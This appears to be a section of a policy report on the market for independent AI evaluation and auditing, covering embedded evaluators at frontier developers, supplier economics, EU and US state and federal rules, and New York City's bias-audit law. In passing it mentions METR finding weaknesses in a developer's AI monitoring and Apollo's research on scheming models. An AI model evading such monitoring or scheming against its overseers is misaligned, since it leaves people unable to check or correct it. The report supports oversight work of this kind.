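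- The developer should make a senior employee responsible for responding, and publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to continuous assessment, while OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, the researchers would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-up after events such as serious incidents. Transluce's right to disclose refused requests for access does follow the spirit of the second recommendation. These terms depend on what each evaluator can negotiate, since neither the forum nor the researchers can require a developer to accept them.

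### From short projects to standing teams

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 took six weekdays. A supplier can fit a project that short between other jobs and reuse much of the test for the next client. An embedded team needs people who can stay for months, pass the developer's vetting, and learn how its systems work. The supplier has to hire them before it knows how much work there will be.

If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including salary and overheads, a team of six would cost $2.4 million a year. The $71 million that METR's donors have committed would fund that team for almost 30 years if METR spent it on nothing else. Anthropic's expected investment of $200 million a year would pay for 500 evaluators at the same rate. There are probably nowhere near 500 experienced frontier evaluators looking for work, so much of the money would have to go toward training people, building tools and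 buying computing power, which fits the companies' description of the investment as building capacity.

Accenture has advantages in an expansion of this size. It can move staff from other work, withstand a slow start, and handle the contracts and background checks that take up a small nonprofit's time. It also knows how ordinary businesses use AI, which could help it connect frontier evaluation with the much larger group of customers for general AI assurance. For example, Accenture might learn how a model fails during training and, as far as confidentiality allows, use that knowledge to design better checks for a bank that uses the model.

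The specialists have more of a public record in the hardest parts of the work. METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Apollo had spent years studying scheming. A consultancy can hire such experts, as Accenture did in effect by bringing in Faculty, but spending more does not quickly increase their number. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access.

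In the short term, embedded work may reduce the supply of other testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that because few organizations are qualified to do embedded assessments, evaluators may have to take staff from pre-deployment tests and research. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI. Growing demand could attract more people to the field over time. Accenture's investment might help most if some of the evaluators it trains later join or start other organizations.

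### A market with a handful of customers

Only a few companies train frontier models, and at the end of 2026 two of them had embedded programs with named outside partners. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. Several developers have also promised to use outside auditors or evaluators under a voluntary accord with the White House. Even if every frontier developer started a program, a supplier would have few possible customers.

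This makes each customer very important. Suppose a specialist firm earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from a team inside one developer. If the developer ends the arrangement, the firm immediately loses 60% of its income and could offer the team to only a handful of other customers. Accenture could easily survive such a loss because it earns tens of billions of dollars a year from other clients. METR would lose no fees, but it would lose the access that makes its reports possible, and its donors might then question what their money was funding.

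Confidentiality makes the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with one of the developer's competitors, and OpenAI includes cooling-off periods in its protocols. If such rules also applied to new assignments, an evaluator who had spent a year inside OpenAI could not move directly to a team at Anthropic. The supplier would need separate staff for each developer, or other work for some people between assignments. A large consultancy can manage that much more easily than a nonprofit.

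A developer can also remove a supplier from the market by buying it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, other developers would probably have been reluctant to let Goodfire's staff examine their models. At that price, a sale would have been worth far more to Goodfire's investors than years of assessment fees.

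Anthropic has said publicly that pooled or government funding for evaluation would be better than paying Accenture directly, but that neither was available yet. The Decoder reports that Anthropic went further in an earlier policy framework, calling for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system to rate and assign them, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one. With a shared fund and assigned evaluators, a small supplier would not have to win each developer as a customer and could keep its staff employed if one developer's program ended. The supplier would still depend on developers for access unless a law required them to provide it.

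## How do laws, and laws still expected, create paying customers?

Laws bring evaluators paying customers in three ways. A law can require companies to hire an auditor, as American securities law does for companies that sell shares to the public. It can impose a duty that companies may meet on their own, though an outsider's report makes compliance easier to prove. A law that has not yet taken effect or passed can also lead companies to prepare early and evaluators to hire staff for the work they expect.

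Evaluators' most reliable income comes from laws that require outside evaluation, because every company covered has to buy one. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, bars employers from using certain tools without a recent bias audit. Where outside evidence is useful but not required, a company's decision to buy depends on how likely it thinks a regulator is to doubt its own claims. Expected laws are the riskiest basis for a business, because legislators can weaken or postpone a bill after a supplier has hired staff.

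In December 2026, no American or European law in force required a developer to hire an auditor for its frontier models, but Illinois will require this from 2028.

### High-risk systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, matters most for general AI assurance. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores people for loans or helps control a medical device.

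Most sellers can do this check themselves. Under Article 43 of the act, a company that makes recruitment or credit-scoring software assesses its own product and signs a declaration. A seller of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must hire a notified body (an assessor approved by a national authority) unless the seller has fully applied official European standards or specifications. If the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, the notified body that examines the product also examines the AI. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, so these customers eventually have to return to renew them.

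Self-assessment also creates some demand for paid outside help. An AI seller that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A small maker of recruitment software may therefore pay a specialist to test for bias and help write the technical file, even though it signs the declaration alone.

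The EU's delays to its AI rules have hurt suppliers who prepared early. The duties for recruitment software and similar systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A consultancy that hired ten specialists at €100,000 a year each for the original 2026 date would pay them about €1.3 million during the 16-month delay. It could recover some of this by selling preparatory work, but its clients now have less reason to hurry.

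### General-purpose models in Europe

A different part of the AI Act covers frontier developers and has applied since August 2025. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It does not require the developer to use an outside evaluator.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to doing so. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to having independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and good information security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

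The commitment has two exceptions. A signatory needs no outside evaluator if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. This could cover many minor updates but should rarely cover a developer's most capable new model. A signatory is also excused if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

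The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the code as a source of income for them. A developer that offers a low fee or only a week of access might find no willing evaluator and still technically meet its commitment. The Commission would have to judge whether the developer had made a serious search.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. An outside evaluation costing €1 million would be cheap if it even slightly reduced the chance of such a fine. The Commission could also hire evaluators directly as independent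 experts, in addition to its €9 million tender.

### California and New York

California and New York require disclosure but no audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen notes that they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

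SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The disclosure may still lead some developers to buy evaluations, because customers and journalists can see who used outside evaluators. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the absence of mandatory audits as intentional. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem for this to work.

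New York's RAISE Act once included an annual audit. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that legislators dropped it before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, while JD Supra described it as still in the signed text, with pending amendments that might remove it. The disagreement no longer matters to a supplier, because Hochul signed the amended act on March 27, 2026 (AlgeriaTech, *What the RAISE Act Does*), and neither New York nor California law has an equivalent of Illinois's audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

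The final RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Every three months, large developers must send a new oversight office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Outside evidence might make the summaries more persuasive, but a developer's own staff can write them.

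### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an annual audit. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The thresholds for revenue and computing power match California's.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mostly means keeping its own published promises. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every major model before release. The auditor can ask to see the contracts and reports, and must describe any material departure from the promise. If the developer never made the promise, or set a danger threshold that most experts consider too high, the auditor has no duty to object. The developer must publish the auditor's report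 within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety.

The act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but it does not require a license or a particular type of firm. A large accountancy firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists, so firms such as Apollo Research could sell their work without running a whole audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

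A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company with $500 million in revenue. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine. Bad publicity would probably deter most developers more than the fine.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise that audits will need. Auditors could wait longer for income. The Illinois act starts requiring developers to have a framework on the same day it starts requiring audits, so an auditor who started at once would have little conduct under the act to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, and some developers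 may not pay for one until late 2028.

### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may create much more work than Illinois. In July 2026 its Senate passed an economic development bill that included rules for frontier developers. The strongest of these rules come from an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which requires a compliance audit very similar to Illinois's. It also requires an independent evaluation of a developer's models at least every 120 days, or at least three a year.

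The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering the models' abilities and the developer's safeguards. They would also examine how far the models could automate AI research, check the developer's latest risk report and state where they disagreed with it. The developer would have to let them use its most capable models and answer relevant questions. Under the amendment, several specialists could divide the work, so SecureBio could assess biological risks while Irregular assessed hacking. The evaluators would publish their reports, but *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

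Evaluators would have to be financially and operationally independent of the developer and certify this to the attorney general. The developer could pay them at reasonable market rates unless the state had arranged other funding. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators, look into licensing them and provide resources for new organizations that wanted to become evaluators. The amendment sets no separate penalty for missing an audit or evaluation.

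Both duties would start on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualified, whichever is later. The attorney general would have a year to develop the plan for standards and funding, so developers might have to hire evaluators before the state had decided what qualifications evaluators need. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), objected that no credible system for AI audits existed and that companies would have to follow a process before the state had provided standards or qualified evaluators. They have a point about the timing, but if the state waits for a mature profession before requiring audits, it might wait indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors without customers.

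Ryan reports that Anthropic has called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI warns that the reviews would delay models useful for cyber defense. OpenAI would rather other states copied Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared Illinois's audit to an annual car inspection and Massachusetts's evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Each company's position fits its commercial interests as well as its stated views on safety. Anthropic already pays for extensive outside evaluation, and a law would make its competitors do the same.

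The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the bill without any frontier AI rules, and that negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since July 30. They had still not agreed on December 3. If they do not finish by January 5, 2027, the bill expires when the session ends.

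### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create two kinds of customer, depending on a company's size over the previous three years.

A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would count as large and would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own framework. The wording on competence, payment and financial interests closely follows Illinois's.

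A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO audits AI developers on a continuing basis, in this case under a license from the Department of Commerce. It would judge whether the developer's safety practices met the bill's standard, which is that safeguards must be adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* likewise says that the audit would certify compliance with a chosen framework, whereas the IVO would assess the framework itself.

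That judgement would be hard to make and risky to sell. An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It would also have to refer any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Suppliers would presumably charge more to take on these responsibilities. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. This would suit a large consultancy that could absorb the risk and hire outside experts.

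A developer that violated its audit or IVO duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Ignoring a duty for a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, far more than Illinois's penalties or any plausible audit fee.

Even after the bill passed, the income would arrive slowly. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would need an IVO only a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the department issued its first license in mid-2028, very large developers would have until mid-2029. This addresses the shortage of evaluators better than a fixed date would, because the year does not start until a qualified supplier exists. The compliance audit would come sooner, within a year of enactment.

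LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee, and Irwin considers it unlikely to pass in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Two other representatives, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told her they were working on legislation with IVOs. Jacobs described a transition period in which the government would do some assessments itself while the market grew.

Federal action could also take customers away. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, including those in the Illinois law. A supplier preparing for Illinois audits would still find buyers under the federal bill, because it requires a very similar audit. The supplier would be worse off if Congress blocked the state laws without requiring an audit of its own.

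### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord included no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that emerged in early December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

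The companies therefore had about four weeks to keep their promise to hire an auditor, and that deadline fell a month before their minimum standards were due. An auditor hired by then might at first have little to audit against. This need not be a problem if the auditor spends January learning how the company works or commenting on the draft standards. But the audit itself has no deadline, so a signed contract for a later audit would apparently be enough to keep the promise, and there is no penalty for missing any of the dates.

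The accord may also lead to fewer than six new auditing contracts, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators and could perhaps extend an existing contract, though an organization that evaluates models may not be the right one to audit internal controls. The other four companies had announced no comparable programs.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. That possibility gives the signatories a reason to keep their promises, and to choose a form of audit they would accept permanently, since a future regulation might copy what they do now.

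### The measures compared

| Measure | Outside party | What it judges | Start | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Notified body, for some products | Compliance with the act | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In law, postponed |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Systemic risks of the model | August 2025; enforcement of the act from August 2026 | None for the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the act | Voluntary code, act in force |
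| California, SB 53 | None | Not applicable | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Not applicable | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | In law |
| Illinois | Competent independent auditor | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | January 2028 for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million | In law |
| Massachusetts | Independent auditors and evaluators | Compliance, and the models' catastrophic risks | January 2027 | No separate penalty in the amendment | In negotiation |
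| FRONTIER Act | Auditor; licensed IVO for the largest developers | Compliance; adequacy of safeguards | One year after enactment for the audit; later for the IVO | $1 million per violation per day | In committee |
| White House accord | External auditor | Not defined in the published deadlines | Hired by December 31, 2026 | None | Voluntary |

A rough calculation suggests that the American mandates would bring in less than developers have already said they expect to spend. Suppose ten developers meet Illinois's thresholds and each audit takes five people six months. At $400,000 a year per person, each audit would cost $1 million, or $10 million a year for all ten. If Massachusetts's evaluations required another five people full-time at each developer, they would add $20 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to invest about $200 million a year in evaluation over five years. Audits could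 cost several times this estimate, but Illinois would still account for only a modest part of the market.

The totals for different states should not be added together. Illinois and Massachusetts describe their compliance audits in almost the same words, so one auditor could probably use the same interviews and records for both and charge little extra for the second report. By copying Illinois's wording, lawmakers made compliance simpler for developers and additional audits less profitable for auditors.

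A shortage of skilled staff may limit sales before budgets do. Irwin reports that there are not enough people with the right skills to run a system as demanding as Massachusetts's. If a law creates demand faster than suppliers can train evaluators, its first effects may be higher fees and less thorough evaluations.

### Does expectation alone create demand?

Companies and governments bought outside evaluations well before any law required them. The British government was buying tests by January 2024, and Google paid outsiders to test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI brought in testers for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture more than 15 months before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

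Some of the timing fits the idea that companies were preparing for laws. EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act by the end of 2023. GPT-5 came out five days after the act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Accenture announcement followed the Illinois law by about two months. A developer that expects to face these duties has good reason to learn how to work with evaluators before mistakes can lead to fines.

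The timing of a purchase is weak evidence that a law prompted it, because almost any purchase in these years would have come shortly before or after a legal development. California legislators debated a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Illinois, New York and Massachusetts followed with their own proposals.

The companies mostly bought tests of models, expert probing and teams to study training and internal use. If they had mainly been preparing for Illinois's requirements, they would probably have bought practice audits of their frameworks and internal controls instead. The services they chose are closer to what the European code and the Massachusetts proposal call for, so expected law could still explain part of the demand. But a company that wanted to know whether its own model was dangerous would buy the same services.

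A shared legal threat cannot by itself explain why some AI developers buy much more outside testing than others. OpenAI and Meta both offered models in Europe and faced the same American bills, yet OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5 and Meta named none for Llama 4. The comparison is imperfect because Meta released Llama 4 a few months earlier, and OpenAI later signed the European code while Meta did not. The companies' own views of the risks, and how much they wanted to be seen as careful, probably mattered too.

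Some purchases had more specific motives. The British government had no audit law to obey and was buying expertise it lacked, while Google and OpenAI had their own release decisions to support. Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement soon after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's call for embedded evaluators. It may have wanted to show that embedding evaluators was practical, partly to influence the laws that would follow. If so, Anthropic was preparing for a law it expected and also trying to bring that law about.

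Expected laws can also delay purchases. A company that does not know which standard future audits will use may wait, because an audit against the wrong standard could be worthless. The postponement of Europe's high-risk rules gave thousands of ordinary companies another reason to wait.

Expected laws seem to affect suppliers more than buyers, because suppliers must hire and train people before they can sell anything. Several states are encouraging them to start. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia law under which a legislative commission will study how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and two California measures on standards for IVOs and a registry of AI auditors. None of these measures creates customers, but they make future customers more plausible. Accenture's five-year plan also extends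 well beyond the start of Illinois's audits.

This kind of preparation can be expensive when the expected requirement does not become law. Irwin traces proposals for mandatory frontier audits back to SB 1047, which failed, and the New York clause, which legislators dropped. A firm that had hired auditors in 2024 in anticipation of SB 1047 would have needed other work for them until 2028. Apollo Research and Irregular did not have to take that risk, because developers and governments were already paying for their tests.

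The December 31 deadline is a clearer test of whether White House pressure creates customers than most of the earlier purchases were. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had not announced embedded programs, and no law required them to hire an auditor by that date. If all four hire auditors within the same few weeks, White House pressure will explain this much better than a sudden change in how each company views its own risks.

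## Who decides whether an AI audit is any good?

For most AI audits, only the auditor and the client decide whether the work is good. Several laws now require or encourage companies to buy an outside assessment, but few specify who is competent to do one or assign anyone to check the result. The main exception is Europe's notified bodies, which need a national authority's approval. Governments, evaluators, developers and insurers have all proposed remedies, but they define quality very differently.

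A client that cannot judge an audit will tend to choose on price. Suppose a careful bias audit costs the supplier $40,000 and a superficial one $10,000. A client would pay up to $45,000 for the careful audit and $12,000 for the superficial one, but the two reports look alike. If the client thinks half of all suppliers are careful, it will pay at most $28,500, the average of the two. Careful suppliers lose money at that price, so they switch to superficial audits or leave the market. Once clients realize that only superficial audits remain, they will pay at most $12,000. Outside audits are meant to solve this problem for buyers of AI, but the market for audits can have the same problem.

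Careful work can cost much more than it does in this example. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's short inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens. An evaluator that read a tenth of the records could have charged far less, and few readers would have known what it had missed.

Some clients would choose a superficial audit even if they could tell it from a thorough one. A company that needs a report only to satisfy a law gains nothing from an auditor who looks harder, and may lose if the auditor finds something. So someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer, would have to reject poor reports.

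### What New York City's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 5, 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer cannot use the software to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the software.

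The audit compares how often the software favors different groups. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the software moves forward. For software that gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

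Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Suppose an employer uses the same software to screen applicants for two kinds of job:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Sales | 60 of 200 (30%) | 48 of 200 (24%) | 0.80 |
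| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 |

Without making an arithmetic error, an auditor could report either 0.73, which is below the threshold, by using all the data, or 0.80, which just meets it, by using only the sales data.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists the minimum calculations for an audit. Auditors must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. They can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They should use records of real applicants, but can use test data if there are too few records for a statistically meaningful result.

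The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the software picks good candidates. Software that chose at random among thousands of applicants would be useless to an employer but would have impact ratios close to 1.0. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

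### How many employers published an audit

Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits published by 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They searched as a determined job applicant might, looking through the employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

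| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers for which the researchers found no audit did not necessarily break the law. It covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists a human decision, and each employer decides whether its own use qualifies. Two companies could use the same software and reach different answers because one gives the score more weight. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

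The sample also consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships. Employers of shop or warehouse workers might use more automated screening, or publish less about it.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But some auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, failed the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

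The employers' incentives could explain the difference. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, the city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but only if the city discovers the violation and counts it once a day. Its lawyers might reasonably decide that publishing nothing is cheaper. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

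### What the auditors said

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of auditing. It is based on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, most of them auditors. The large consultancies were not doing these audits at the time, so the interviews mostly reflect the experience of smaller suppliers.

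The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the calculations and wrote the report, some advised on how to fix problems, and others certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. The city had no list of approved auditors and required no qualification, so any organization could do the work if it had no financial stake in the employer or the software. Some employers had another department do the audit and called that independent, although the city's guidance says that the business using the software can't audit it.

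Auditors had more trouble with the data than with the formula. The law applies to employers, but software vendors often hold the records, so auditors had to negotiate for them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be "very easy" to pick rows of data that gave excellent results, and that the city's guidance barely covered how to choose a sample. Others described prohibited practices, such as guessing applicants' race or sex from their names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

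If half the applicants were men and half were women, that assumption might not distort the totals much. But the auditor also needs to know which of the selected applicants were women, and a national average can't show that. An impact ratio calculated from invented data would look just as precise in the published report as one calculated from real records.

The same law produced very different reports, from a bare table of ratios to a broad review of the employer's controls. A client comparing prices had little reason to choose the broader review, since both met the legal minimum. Software could also produce the minimum cheaply, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their auditing company, Eticas, built to do this. They warn that automation does not solve problems such as unreliable data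 and groups that the required categories leave out.

The law did have some useful effects. Auditors said it prompted clients to document their software and discuss how they used it, and some clients went on to buy broader advice. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found the same reaction among other employers. If the software was biased, dropping it could help applicants, but the recruiters who took over might have been no fairer.

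### What the comptroller found

About 14 months after the law took effect, around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied largely on complaints, which is a poor way to find hidden violations because an applicant rejected by undisclosed software does not know there is anything to complain about.

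In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its finding that enforcement was "ineffective". The comptroller's staff criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's own checks.

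*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. A single company could account for more than one case, so this does not show that 17 companies broke the law. The gap suggests, though, that the department missed most of what a more careful reviewer could find.

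DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DiNapoli made 13 recommendations and that the city promised improvements. Better enforcement would probably lead more employers to buy audits, but it would not by itself improve the audits, because a department that checks whether a report exists may still accept one based on a badly chosen sample.

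The researchers who studied the law suggest several changes that would affect quality more directly. The city could define the software by what it does, which would give employers less room to exempt themselves. It could also collect all the reports in one place, in a standard format, and set a minimum ratio. Groves and colleagues also propose an oversight body for AI auditors modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the American firms that audit public companies.

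Frontier audits under Illinois law should avoid one of New York's problems. The Illinois duty depends on revenue and computing power, so a developer can't easily decide that it is exempt. But the requirement of "demonstrated competence" will mean little unless the state is willing to challenge a developer's choice of auditor. California may go further. Stan reports that its legislators passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

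### Certifying people, processes or firms

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI audits. It could certify the individuals who do the audits, certify the processes they use, or have the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredit their firms. It chose to start by certifying individuals.

Under the first approach, for example, testers at a small company that checks hospital software for errors would earn a professional qualification. Under the second, the company would earn a certificate for its testing procedure. Under the third, UKAS would assess whether the company as a whole was competent, impartial and consistent.

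The UK government had several reasons not to start by certifying assurance processes. Certification is slow and expensive, as cybersecurity firms have found. Assurance firms also often combine methods differently for each client, so one certificate would cover only part of a job. Best practice is still changing, and a certificate could make a method look settled when experts still disagree about it. It could also discourage firms from replacing that method with a better one.

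Accrediting firms is hard for similar reasons. Their work varies so much that a general test of competence would be difficult to write, and few standards exist for assessing them. The government thought certifying firms' management systems might be the most practical near-term option, and UKAS was already running a pilot for bodies that certify how organizations manage AI.

An auditor who understands statistics, law and the limits of a dataset can work with many methods and adapt when the tests change. The government also had a recent model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity workers, and BCS was already calling for a register of AI assurance professionals. The government proposed starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

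Starting with individual auditors is reasonable, but it would not have prevented many of the failures in New York. Even a highly qualified auditor can't calculate a reliable ratio if the vendor withholds the data. The client also chooses how much of the auditor's time to buy, and can keep the report private. The roadmap's proposed guidelines on the information that auditors need from clients would partly address these problems, though they would be voluntary at first.

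The consortium that will prepare the profession started work in June 2026, with BCS as chair. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes three tasks for its first year:

- write a voluntary code of ethics
- set out the skills that each kind of assurance job requires
- map the data and other information that providers need from clients

techUK itself leads a group that represents companies building, buying and using AI. NPL and the UK AI Security Institute contribute work on measurement and innovation. BCS has experience in certifying professionals, but it also offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI and could gain from a scheme that made such qualifications more valuable.

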